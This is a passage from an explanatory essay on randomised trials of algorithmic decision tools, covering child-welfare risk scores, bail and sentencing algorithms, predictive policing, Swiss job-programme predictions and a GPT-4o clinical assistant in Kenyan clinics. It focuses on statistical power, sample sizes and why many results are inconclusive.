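The trial included 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers randomised mothers, placed children in the same group as their mother, and kept them there for any later reports. Keeping the groups fixed mattered because the average child appeared in 2.2 reports during the trial. Douglas County, also in Colorado, arranged a randomised trial of its own tool, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019). That trial randomised teams by day, so a family could move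 between groups. If each report has a 50% chance of getting the score, half of the families that start without it will have had it by their second report, and three-quarters by their third. The two groups become more alike, which makes longer-term effects harder to detect.

Keeping each family in one group did not stop workers from learning, because the same teams handled both groups. With the tool, teams more often discussed siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by drawing attention to relevant information that it did not contain. A team could easily have adopted the same habits in cases without a score, and the trial would then underestimate the tool's benefit.

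### What happened to the children

The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including visits for injuries, self-harm and exposure to drugs. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.10 to almost zero. The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, which matters because the interval only just excludes zero.

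The evidence on injuries alone is a little weaker. In the February 2026 revision, hospital admissions involving injuries fell from 16.6 per 100 children to 13.2, a drop of 21%. The interval runs from a 43% drop to a 2% increase, so the result is narrowly inconclusive. An earlier version reported a 29% drop, based on children referred during the trial's first year. The researchers could follow those children for longer, but they had not planned to restrict the analysis to them.

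Families might also have avoided hospitals because they feared another report, which would have made children appear safer than they were. In an earlier version, the researchers checked hospital visits for cancer and COVID-19, which maltreatment should not affect, and found no difference between the groups. This makes avoidance less likely, although a parent might hide a suspicious bruise and still seek treatment for cancer.

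The results on race are much less certain. Without the tool, the investigation rate was 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for other children. In the January 2025 version of the paper, the tool reduced the gap, mainly because teams investigated fewer Black children with low scores. But only 3.6% of the children were recorded as Black, or about 85 in each group. If teams investigated half of them, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 15 points, and wider after accounting for siblings. A trial of this size could therefore easily fail to detect a 10-point reduction, which would halve the gap.

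In 2023, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* cited the Colorado trial as showing that the tool had removed 50% of the racial gap in investigations and 56% of the gap in hospital visits, both marked as statistically significant. The 2026 revision corrects a software error in the earlier work, and the change in hospital disparities is no longer statistically significant. The tool may still have reduced these disparities, but the trial is not strong evidence that it did.

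In a second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors had a risk score, the highest-risk children received more services and more foster-care placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. They found no evidence that racial disparities had widened. In Colorado, by contrast, the tool did not lead workers to concentrate on children with high scores, so the results in the two counties may have different explanations.

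Later reports also measure harm less directly than injuries do. Allegheny County stopped predicting later reports because they could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, according to its 2024 summary, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. In Northampton, some of the fall in reports might have happened because children in foster care were no longer at home. Even so, random assignment makes it much easier to attribute the fall to the score than a before-and-after study would.

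### Why agencies seldom randomise

The law sometimes rules out part of a trial. In Colorado, workers must investigate certain allegations whatever the child's score, so Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm made the decisions. They estimated a best case for such a group instead, and could not distinguish it statistically from workers using the tool. They could still randomise the information that workers saw, because the workers made every decision.

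Officials may also reasonably object that a lottery treats similar families differently, but chance already affects how agencies treat people. In the Colorado county, three or four teams met each morning, and their members changed from day to day, so a family's outcome could depend on who attended the meeting. A lottery adds another source of chance, but it does not favour families who are wealthier or better at dealing with officials.

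Fear of blame may be harder to overcome. If a child dies after a score of 20 was withheld from the team for the trial, the agency's director will have to explain why the team did not see it. The director would not face that question if the agency had never bought the tool or had given it to every team, even if the same child had died. But if every team had the tool, the director would probably never learn whether it had caused other deaths by drawing attention away from children with low scores.

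The usual reply is that withholding a tool at random wrongs no one when nobody knows whether it helps. A family without the score might miss a benefit or avoid a harm, and it still gets the agency's normal service. The Colorado county also made the tool available for all families once the trial ended, so the trial only delayed access.

However, officials who buy a tool usually think it is more likely to help than to harm. Suppose they believe there is a 60% chance that it will prevent 20 serious injuries a year and a 40% chance that it will cause 20. On average, they expect it to prevent four a year. They would therefore expect withholding it from half of families for a year to result in two more serious injuries, on average, and can't honestly say that the two groups have equal prospects.

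Officials may still have good reason to run the trial. If it shows which belief is correct, the agency can keep a helpful tool or drop a harmful one. The expected benefit in later years rises from four prevented injuries to 12, because the agency has a 60% chance of preventing 20 and no longer risks causing any. Within a year of the trial's end, this gain more than makes up for what was lost by running it. This argument holds only if the trial is large enough to show which belief is correct and officials are willing to abandon the tool if it proves harmful.

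## How much of a score reaches the decision and the outcome

A well-run trial can find little difference between cases with and without a risk tool and leave officials unsure why. The scores may be poor, staff may ignore them, or the decisions may have little influence on what people do next. For a bail tool to prevent a missed hearing, a judge has to see the score and make a different decision because of it, and that decision has to change the defendant's behaviour.

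Suppose judges read the score in 80% of cases and change their decision in 10% of the cases where they read it. Each changed decision has a 20% chance of preventing a missed hearing. The total effect is

0.80 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.016,

or 16 missed hearings prevented per 1,000 defendants. If training persuaded judges to read every score, the total would rise only to 20. If bail hardly ever changed anyone's behaviour, the total would be close to zero however good the scores were.

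Even this small figure is optimistic, because it leaves out changed decisions that lead to a missed hearing. A tool usually makes judges stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, so its effects can cancel out.

### The trial in Dane County

The PSA trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced evidence on each of these steps. At a defendant's first hearing, a court commissioner chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, a written promise to return that requires no payment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the commissioner a PSA printout only in even-numbered cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival and nobody else knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into. The printout showed the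 scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Commissioners also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family or time in the area.

The PSA printout changed decisions. Griffin and colleagues found that, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners gave signature bonds to 58% without the PSA and 45% with it. Most of the shift was to cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30%, while higher bail rose from 23% to 25%.

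Outcomes hardly changed. Over two years, the evaluators found new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. They also found no statistically significant difference in violent crime, missed hearings, racial fairness or the number of days people spent in jail before their cases ended. The lack of a difference in jail days may help explain the other results. Bail can prevent crime by keeping people in jail or by deterring those who would lose the money. If the additional bail was small enough for most people to pay, it could work only by deterrence.

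Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. This comparison leaves out anyone who stayed in jail throughout. Those people may have been the riskiest of the high scorers, so the PSA may have sorted people somewhat better than it appears.

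The other explanation is that bail seldom changes behaviour. Using statistical assumptions, the evaluators estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after, for example, low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way.

### Thirteen points times 5%

Imai and colleagues derive a formula that connects the decision to the outcome:

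fall in new crime = share of people whom bail would stop × rise in their chance of getting bail.

It holds if the tool affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision and if bail never causes anyone to offend. The researchers acknowledge that bail could do so, for example by putting defendants under financial strain.

The share of defendants with a score of 5 who were given cash bail of any amount rose by 13 percentage points. For every 1,000 such defendants, commissioners would impose bail on 130 more people. If bail prevented 5% of those 130 from offending, that would be six or seven people, or about 0.65 percentage points across all 1,000. Only a very large trial could detect an effect that small.

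This is an illustration because neither number exactly matches the one in the formula. The 5% covers all arrested people, and the 13 points cover everyone with a score of 5, whether or not bail would stop them from committing a new crime. If bail would stop 5% of the high scorers, new crime could have fallen by as much as 5 points had the PSA directed the additional bail to those 5%, but it would not have fallen if the additional bail had gone only to other people.

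Data from the trial's first year suggest that the effect across all defendants is probably smaller still. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared commissioners' decisions with the PSA's recommendations in cases with and without the printout. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, their counts imply that commissioners imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond, cash bail fell from 15% to 11% with the printout. These changes almost cancelled out, so commissioners imposed cash bail in about a quarter of all cases with or without it. If 5% of people respond to bail, regardless of the PSA's recommendation, the net effect on new crime would be about 0.02 percentage points.

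The PSA could have done better than that only by moving bail towards people who respond to it, which its scores do not predict.

The same data show why agreement with a tool is a poor measure of its influence. Commissioners made the decision that the PSA recommended in about 76% of cases with the printout and 70% without it. The printout therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with an interval from about 1.7 to 9.5.

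The tool may have had a clearer effect on consistency. The interim report *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) found that the type and amount of bail varied much less among cases with the printout than among cases without it. A county that wants similar defendants to get similar treatment might value this even if crime does not fall.

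### What "no effect" leaves open

The first-year studies used much less data than the final evaluation. Greiner and colleagues had one year of follow-up on 2,262 arrests, roughly a fifth of the information they expected to have eventually, and wrote that it was too early to draw conclusions. Imai and colleagues counted only each person's first arrest, which left 1,891 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the same data. The intervals are simple to calculate from the published counts for the 1,891 cases.

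| Outcome in the first-year sample | With PSA | Without PSA | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crime | 27.3% | 28.0% | −0.7 | −4.7 to +3.4 |
| Missed court | 29.7% | 29.3% | +0.5 | −3.6 to +4.6 |
| New violent crime | 6.3% | 5.2% | +1.1 | −1.0 to +3.2 |

All three results are inconclusive. The interval for violent crime runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about three-fifths. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi nevertheless call a trial of 1,891 cases "reasonably powered" and its result null. That is fair if the question is whether the PSA transformed the court, but a county would care if new crime rose or fell by 3 percentage points, and these data can't rule out either.

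Imai and colleagues also found hints that the PSA made commissioners more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men it rated as risky. Only 400 of the 1,891 cases involved women, so later studies should test this result before anyone acts on it.

The final sample is larger, but Griffin and colleagues' summary gives neither its size nor any intervals. If arrests continued at the first year's rate, there would have been about 5,700 over the whole trial, and the interval around the 1-point difference in new crime would run from a fall of about 1.3 points to a rise of about 3.3. This rough calculation treats every arrest as a separate person and uses rounded percentages. Even so, it suggests that a large benefit is unlikely, but that a small benefit, no effect or a modest harm all remain possible.

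The evaluators claim that the PSA had no effect and caused no harm, which is more than their results support. They also write that a difference which is not statistically significant is most likely due to chance, but a non-significant result indicates only that a difference of this size would not be surprising if the tool did nothing. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* also describes the PSA as having no impact on these outcomes, but it describes harm more accurately, stating that the study "did not identify any harmful effects".

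The county was also holding first hearings sooner, sending more text-message reminders and replacing some arrests with citations. These pretrial reforms applied to both halves of the trial, so they do not bias the comparison, but they may have left the PSA less room to improve outcomes. If a text message is enough to bring a defendant to court, the commissioner's bail decision does not change whether that defendant appears.

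### Virginia's judges and young defendants

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for non-violent felonies. The state wanted judges to divert low-risk offenders from jail and prison, but judges made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just on either side of the cut-off for diversion. Narrowly qualifying reduced the chance of going to jail or prison by 6 percentage points and sentence length by about 23%. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended it.

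Stevenson and Doleac then compared defendants eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the reform. The overall incarceration rate for non-violent offenders did not change, and the estimate was precise enough to count as a null result. Judges had become harsher with high scorers and more lenient with low scorers by about the same amount. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

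In Virginia, unlike in Dane County, the decision affected behaviour, as incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. A more likely explanation is that judges were pursuing other aims. Young people get higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The reform raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

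A sentencing judge may legitimately consider blame as well as risk, so not all these overrides should count as errors. A study that measures only reoffending does not measure whether a sentence is fairer to a 19-year-old. The overrides still limited what the tool could do for public safety, because age is one of its most important inputs.

In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the tool produced no "detectable gains" in public safety or reduced incarceration, a more careful phrase than "no effect". They also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the diversion recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulation suggested less incarceration, shorter sentences and slightly more reoffending. Judges' discretion may have prevented a little crime, but also the reduction in incarceration that Virginia wanted.

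### Judges who beat the algorithm and judges who trail it

A bail judge has fewer legitimate reasons to depart from a risk score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the law allows judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. Across 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

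To find out whether these overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 83% with the lowest scores. Because cases were assigned almost at random, they could estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating from more lenient judges.

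An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random. Across all judges, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, with an interval from about 1.4 to 3.4.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an override rate alone does not show whether overrides help. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had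 been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm looks solid if the extrapolation is sound. It held when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent crimes. But without using the random assignment, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse. The estimate that 10% of judges beat the algorithm is also uncertain. Its standard error is about 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%.

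This seems to conflict with the finding by Ben-Michael and colleagues that the PSA alone would have made more mistakes than Dane County's commissioners. Part of the reason may be that the two studies compare algorithms with people differently. The PSA did worse largely because it recommended cash bail too often, and Angelova and colleagues remove that kind of disadvantage by holding the release rate fixed. The information available may also matter, since judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, whereas Dane County's commissioners could hear from lawyers on both sides.

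Angelova and colleagues also had no group of judges working without the tool. They show what the court could gain by removing judges' discretion, but they can't measure what it gained by introducing the scores, because a judge who does worse than the algorithm might have done even worse without seeing its scores.

### Caseworkers who did not look

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a 2005 trial in 21 Swiss employment offices, where the score often did not reach the caseworker's decision. For each jobseeker, a statistical system predicted how many months of stable work would follow from each type of programme, such as a language course or computer training. It marked the best options in green and the worst in red. The researchers randomly gave about half of the 283 caseworkers access to these predictions through a website, which recorded every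 time they looked.

Caseworkers with access looked up the predictions for only 37% of their jobseekers, and 21 caseworkers never looked at any. Caseworkers with access chose the system's top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers, the same share as those without access. The researchers ruled out the possibility that caseworkers were already making the choices the system would have recommended, because the patterns of choices and recommendations were very different. Even looking at a prediction had no clear effect on the choice of programme. Because access had about zero effect on caseworkers' choices, the trial could not show whether following the predictions would have helped anyone find work.

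The caseworkers had received a one-hour introduction to the system and no incentive to use it. Many also had different goals from the government. Swiss law prioritizes getting people back to work quickly, but in a survey only about 25% of caseworkers named this as their main goal for low-skilled clients, while about 40% named improving the client's personal situation. A prediction of months in work is of limited interest to caseworkers with other goals.

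### The tool, the training or the institution

The Swiss trial is a fair test of what the employment offices introduced, which was a website, an hour's training and complete freedom to ignore the advice. An official considering the same package can reasonably conclude that it would achieve little. But the trial provides almost no evidence about how good the predictions were.

Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers to follow recommendations during a pilot. This would make the predictions testable, but the trial would no longer measure how caseworkers ordinarily use the system. If the agency later stopped the payments, caseworkers might go back to ignoring the system, and the pilot's benefit would disappear. The payments could also discourage caseworkers from using what they know about a client's motivation or personality. An agency would need one group with payments to test the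 predictions and another without them to test ordinary use.

Some American employment programmes took the choice away from staff. Behncke and colleagues describe a Michigan pilot that compared referrals based on a statistical model with random referrals, and found that using the model improved employment cost-effectively. That design tests the predictions much more directly, but it does not show whether the model chose better than caseworkers would have.

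Incentives can change how often the same judges follow the same tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. An evaluation covering only the weeks before an election would greatly overstate the tool's usual influence. Misconduct rates changed little, so closer compliance brought no noticeable benefit.

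A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges got explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendations changed the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge may find it easier to release someone if following an official recommendation means less blame when things go wrong. A court that kept the scores but dropped the recommendations could therefore get a different result from the same algorithm.

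The estimate that only 5% of people in Dane County respond to bail is a finding about bail rather than the PSA. If it is right, even a perfect predictor of crime would have achieved little more than the PSA by guiding the same decision. The county could gain more from finding a response that changes behaviour, and it could use less cash bail without a better score to tell it whom to release.

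## Rare outcomes, small effects and too few cases

In Dane County, giving commissioners the PSA might have reduced new crime among high scorers by about 0.65 percentage points. Even a reduction that small could be worthwhile, because a printout costs very little, but detecting it would require an enormous trial.

### How many cases a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and usually count an effect as detected if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. For two groups of equal size, a good approximation is

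cases per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d².

Here p is the share of cases with the outcome (the midpoint of the two groups' rates if they differ much), and d is the difference between those rates. Both are fractions, so 27% is 0.27. The term p × (1 − p) measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies by chance. The 16 comes from two values listed in *Statistical primer*, 1.96 for the 95% interval and 0.84 for 80% power. Adding them, squaring the sum and doubling the result because both groups vary gives 15.7, which rounds to 16.

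To detect a fall of 0.65 percentage points from 27%, a trial would need 16 × 0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 0.0065² cases per group by the formula, or about 75,000. Dane County's trial covered about 2,260 arrests in its first year, so at that rate it would have needed about 66 years to fill both groups.

With an estimated 5,700 arrests, the actual trial had about a 9% chance of detecting an effect of 0.65 points. A significant result could also be misleading, because the estimate would have to be at least 2.3 points, three and a half times the true effect, to reach significance, and about one in 14 significant results would point in the wrong direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists estimates too unstable to trust among the dangers of weak statistical evidence. For new causal claims, it recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual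 0.05, which would require about 70% more cases.

Rare outcomes need larger samples. In each row of this table, an invented tool prevents a fifth of bad outcomes.

| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Cases needed per group | Bad outcomes expected without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 1,500 | 300 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 18,000 | 350 |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 180,000 | 360 |

The last column hardly changes. A study needs to record roughly 300 to 360 bad outcomes in the group without the tool, and if the outcome is rare, that takes a very large number of cases.

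By the same formula, the required sample grows when staff ignore a tool. Suppose a tool prevents four missed hearings per 100 cases when judges use it, but they use it in only half of cases. The average effect is then two per 100. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* points out that halving the effect quadruples the required sample. At that rate of use, the 75,000 per group would become 300,000. The Swiss caseworkers looked up predictions for 37% of their jobseekers, which multiplies the required sample by about seven. Analysing only the cases where staff used the tool doesn't solve the problem, because staff may look at scores mainly in difficult cases, which aren't comparable with the other group.

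Clustering increases the sample again. Patients of the same doctor, or crimes in the same district, tend to resemble each other, so each additional one provides less new information. When a trial randomises doctors or districts, the evaluator has to multiply the sample by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ (rho) measures how alike cases in a cluster are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. Even a tiny ρ matters when clusters are large. If ρ is 0.0056, the sample must be 1.5 times as large with 90 patients per doctor, and 6.6 times as large with 1,000 cases per district. At that value of ρ, a district can never contribute as much information as 180 independent cases, however many it records.

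### Police districts with few crimes

The police experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012 had most of these problems. It was the first published randomised trial of predictive policing, according to RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014). Each month, analysts estimated the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square of a grid. Officers in three randomly chosen districts received maps of the squares where the chance was at least 40%, and the department paid overtime for patrols there. Three matched districts also had overtime patrols, but used ordinary maps of recent crimes.

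The trial therefore tested only whether a predictive map was better than a conventional one. The difference may have been slight, since some officers who saw the new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were.

Compared with the same seven months of the previous year, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district in the prediction districts and by about 24 in the others. The difference is 16 crimes per district, on a base of about 357. The published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 121 fewer crimes to 89 more, or from a third less crime to a quarter more. These figures are inconclusive, although RAND concludes at one point that the programme "did not reduce property crime".

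The six districts recorded about 1,850 property crimes during the trial, but each group had only three districts, and monthly counts of around 50 per district varied widely. RAND estimated the trial's statistical power at about 0.1 to 0.3, and calculated that crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to detect the drop.

The department also carried out the programme unevenly. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers should do in the marked squares, but they never met. One command concentrated on people with serious criminal records and the other on drugs. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to about 400 in the last four.

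In the first four months, property crime in the two districts under the first command fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. RAND rightly treats this result as exploratory. The researchers chose the four-month period partly by looking at how officers' hours had changed, and they ran 18 tests on the same data. Crime in the two groups of districts had also diverged by as much several times in the previous five years. In September and October, after officers had cut their hours by more than half, crime in the two districts stayed below the previous year's level, so the extra patrols are not an obvious explanation.

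*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared more distinct ways of policing. It randomly assigned 20 police districts to four conditions: officers heard about the predicted crime areas at roll call, a marked car patrolled those areas, an unmarked car patrolled them, or staff had no access to the software. One three-month phase covered property crime and another covered violent crime.

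When marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, property crime there was an estimated 31% lower than expected, and 40% lower in the eight hours after a patrol. The other two strategies produced no meaningful reduction. But the areas were so small and had so few crimes that it was difficult to give the trial adequate statistical power.

Counting crimes over a wider area would not have helped much. Suppose the predicted areas contain 3% of a district's property crime. A 31% cut there would reduce the district's total by less than 1%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Ratcliffe and colleagues doubt that the patrols made a noticeable difference to crime across a district or the city.

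The 31% is probably too high, because it is the most favourable result from three strategies and two kinds of crime, and chance usually inflates the largest of several noisy estimates. It also combines the effect of the patrols with that of the predictions. No district sent marked cars to places chosen without the software, so a map of last month's burglaries might have worked equally well. Shreveport's trial made that comparison but was too small to show which method worked better.

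### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to check the officer's notes during the visit, and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

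The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officer had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. The raw rate was therefore slightly higher with the assistant, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer the odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the assistant.

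The likely explanation is that the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the assistant and 401 saw one without it. At another, 90 saw an officer with it and 585 saw one without it. An invented example with two clinics shows how this imbalance can reverse a result.

| | Failures without the assistant | Failures with the assistant |
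|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 95 of 4,000 (2.4%) |

The assistant does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failure is more common. Differences between officers can have a similar effect if a few officers with many patients and many failures happen to be in one group. The adjusted figure is the trial's main result and deserves more weight than the raw one, but it depends on a statistical model that separates the effects of clinics, officers and the assistant using only 196 failures.

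Agweyu and colleagues report that the assistant "did not reduce treatment failure" and that any benefit is probably modest. The first claim is too strong, because the interval includes a 45% reduction in the odds. The second is fair in absolute terms, since they estimate a change of between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The result is inconclusive but leans towards benefit. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the assistant, but they agree partly because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

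The trial was planned to detect a much larger effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. The formula gives a sample size of about 7,900 patients to detect that effect, with a design effect of 1.5 and an allowance for patients lost to follow-up. The researchers aimed for 9,000. The failure rate without the assistant was almost exactly the 2% they had assumed, although they attribute the imprecision partly to an unexpectedly low failure rate. The larger problem was assuming that the assistant would prevent half of all failures. Detecting a fall of 23%, close to the adjusted estimate, would have taken about 39,000 patients.

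### Better notes and fewer errors

The evidence on clinical notes was much clearer. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the assistant as without it. The results for treatment plans and completeness were similar.

This does not show that patients did better. The assistant prompts officers to improve their notes, and they can copy its suggestions into them, so a note can improve more than the care it describes. Even a better diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment and the patient would not have recovered anyway. In this trial, about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the assistant. Officers fully followed its advice in only 195 of 1,000 reviewed cases with a red alert, and partly followed it in another 573. The trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever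 received antibiotics correctly, but the interval was wide.

An earlier study of almost the same tool had more impressive results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics, where half the clinicians at each clinic, chosen at random, had the tool. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which had involved the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

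This study could reach a clear result mainly because errors are common. Its figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in about 57% of visits, and those with it in about 49%. By the formula, before allowing for clustering, detecting that difference takes fewer than 800 visits per group, compared with about 13,000 for a 23% fall in treatment failure.

The earlier study was also inconclusive about patient outcomes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but about 60% of patients had no recorded answer. The physicians judged errors from the written record, as the experts did in the later trial, and agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error. OpenAI funded the earlier study and took part in the analysis, while the Gates Foundation funded the later trial.

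The way Penda introduced the tool may also matter. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4.3%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 3% rise. The 13% fall came later, after managers began coaching clinicians and sharing data on how often clinicians left red alerts unresolved. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics. Clinicians in the earlier study had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. Any who moved into the later trial's comparison group would have kept those habits, which would have made the two groups more alike.

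### Harms too rare for the trial to measure

Hospital admissions and deaths would be more convincing outcomes than notes, but they were very rare. In an unplanned exploratory analysis, 14 patients with the assistant and 17 without it died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, which covers anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling.

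Two independent academics calculated that detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial. By the formula, detecting a fall of a third from 17 in 4,654 requires about 33,000 patients per group, or about 98,000 in total after applying a design effect of 1.5. At the trial's pace, enrolling 100,000 patients would have taken more than two years, by which time the clinics might well have wanted a newer model.

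Agweyu and colleagues call the assistant safe in their summary, but later acknowledge that finding no difference between the groups does not show that they were equally safe. Independent reviewers found no serious event that the assistant had caused. That is reassuring about obvious mistakes, but case reviews are unlikely to reveal a small rise in events that also happen without the assistant.

### Small effects or no effects

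Many results may also be inconclusive because the tools do almost nothing. In 1987 the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" of evaluation, that the expected net impact of a large social programme is zero. Megan Stevenson, who studied Kentucky's bail reform, argued in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023) that most criminal justice interventions tested in randomised trials have had little lasting effect, and that the apparent successes have seldom held up elsewhere. In her view, people's circumstances and institutions tend to return outcomes to where they were.

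If deployed decision algorithms have little or no effect, larger trials would mostly produce narrower confidence intervals around zero. A single small trial can't show whether this is the case. The confidence interval from the Shreveport trial, for example, is consistent both with predictive maps having no effect on crime and with their reducing it by 10%.

Evidence from many trials is more informative than evidence from one. If true effects are near zero, about half of the estimates should favour the comparison group, and the pooled estimate should approach zero as trials accumulate. If effects are small but real, the pooled estimate should settle on one side of zero. This test works only if researchers also publish their disappointing trials, so it is best to list the trials before their results are known.

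Measuring the steps between a score and an outcome also helps show whether the true effect is near zero. In Dane County, the PSA barely changed how many defendants got cash bail, and bail seemed to affect few people's behaviour. The Swiss predictions did not change caseworkers' choices. A near-zero effect is a persuasive explanation in both places because the data show where the score stopped having an effect. Virginia's precise null result for incarceration also supports this explanation, although judges there did change individual sentences.

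This explanation fits other evidence less well. The advising programme at Georgia State raised graduation rates by 7 points, and the two American child-welfare trials found signs of benefit for children. For Penda's assistant, both explanations remain possible. A trial that gave every clinician the tool but randomly assigned coaching would help distinguish them. If patients did better only where coaching increased use of the tool, weak effects elsewhere would be due to how clinics introduced it.

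Whether an effect is too small to matter also depends on what the tool costs. GPT-4o cost Penda about 4 US cents per patient. If the assistant prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the model costs about $8 per failure prevented, not counting software and training. Ruling out large benefits may be enough to reject an expensive tool, but even a tiny benefit may justify a cheap one, so it takes a far larger trial to show that a cheap tool isn't worth using.

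### A mammography trial that reached an answer

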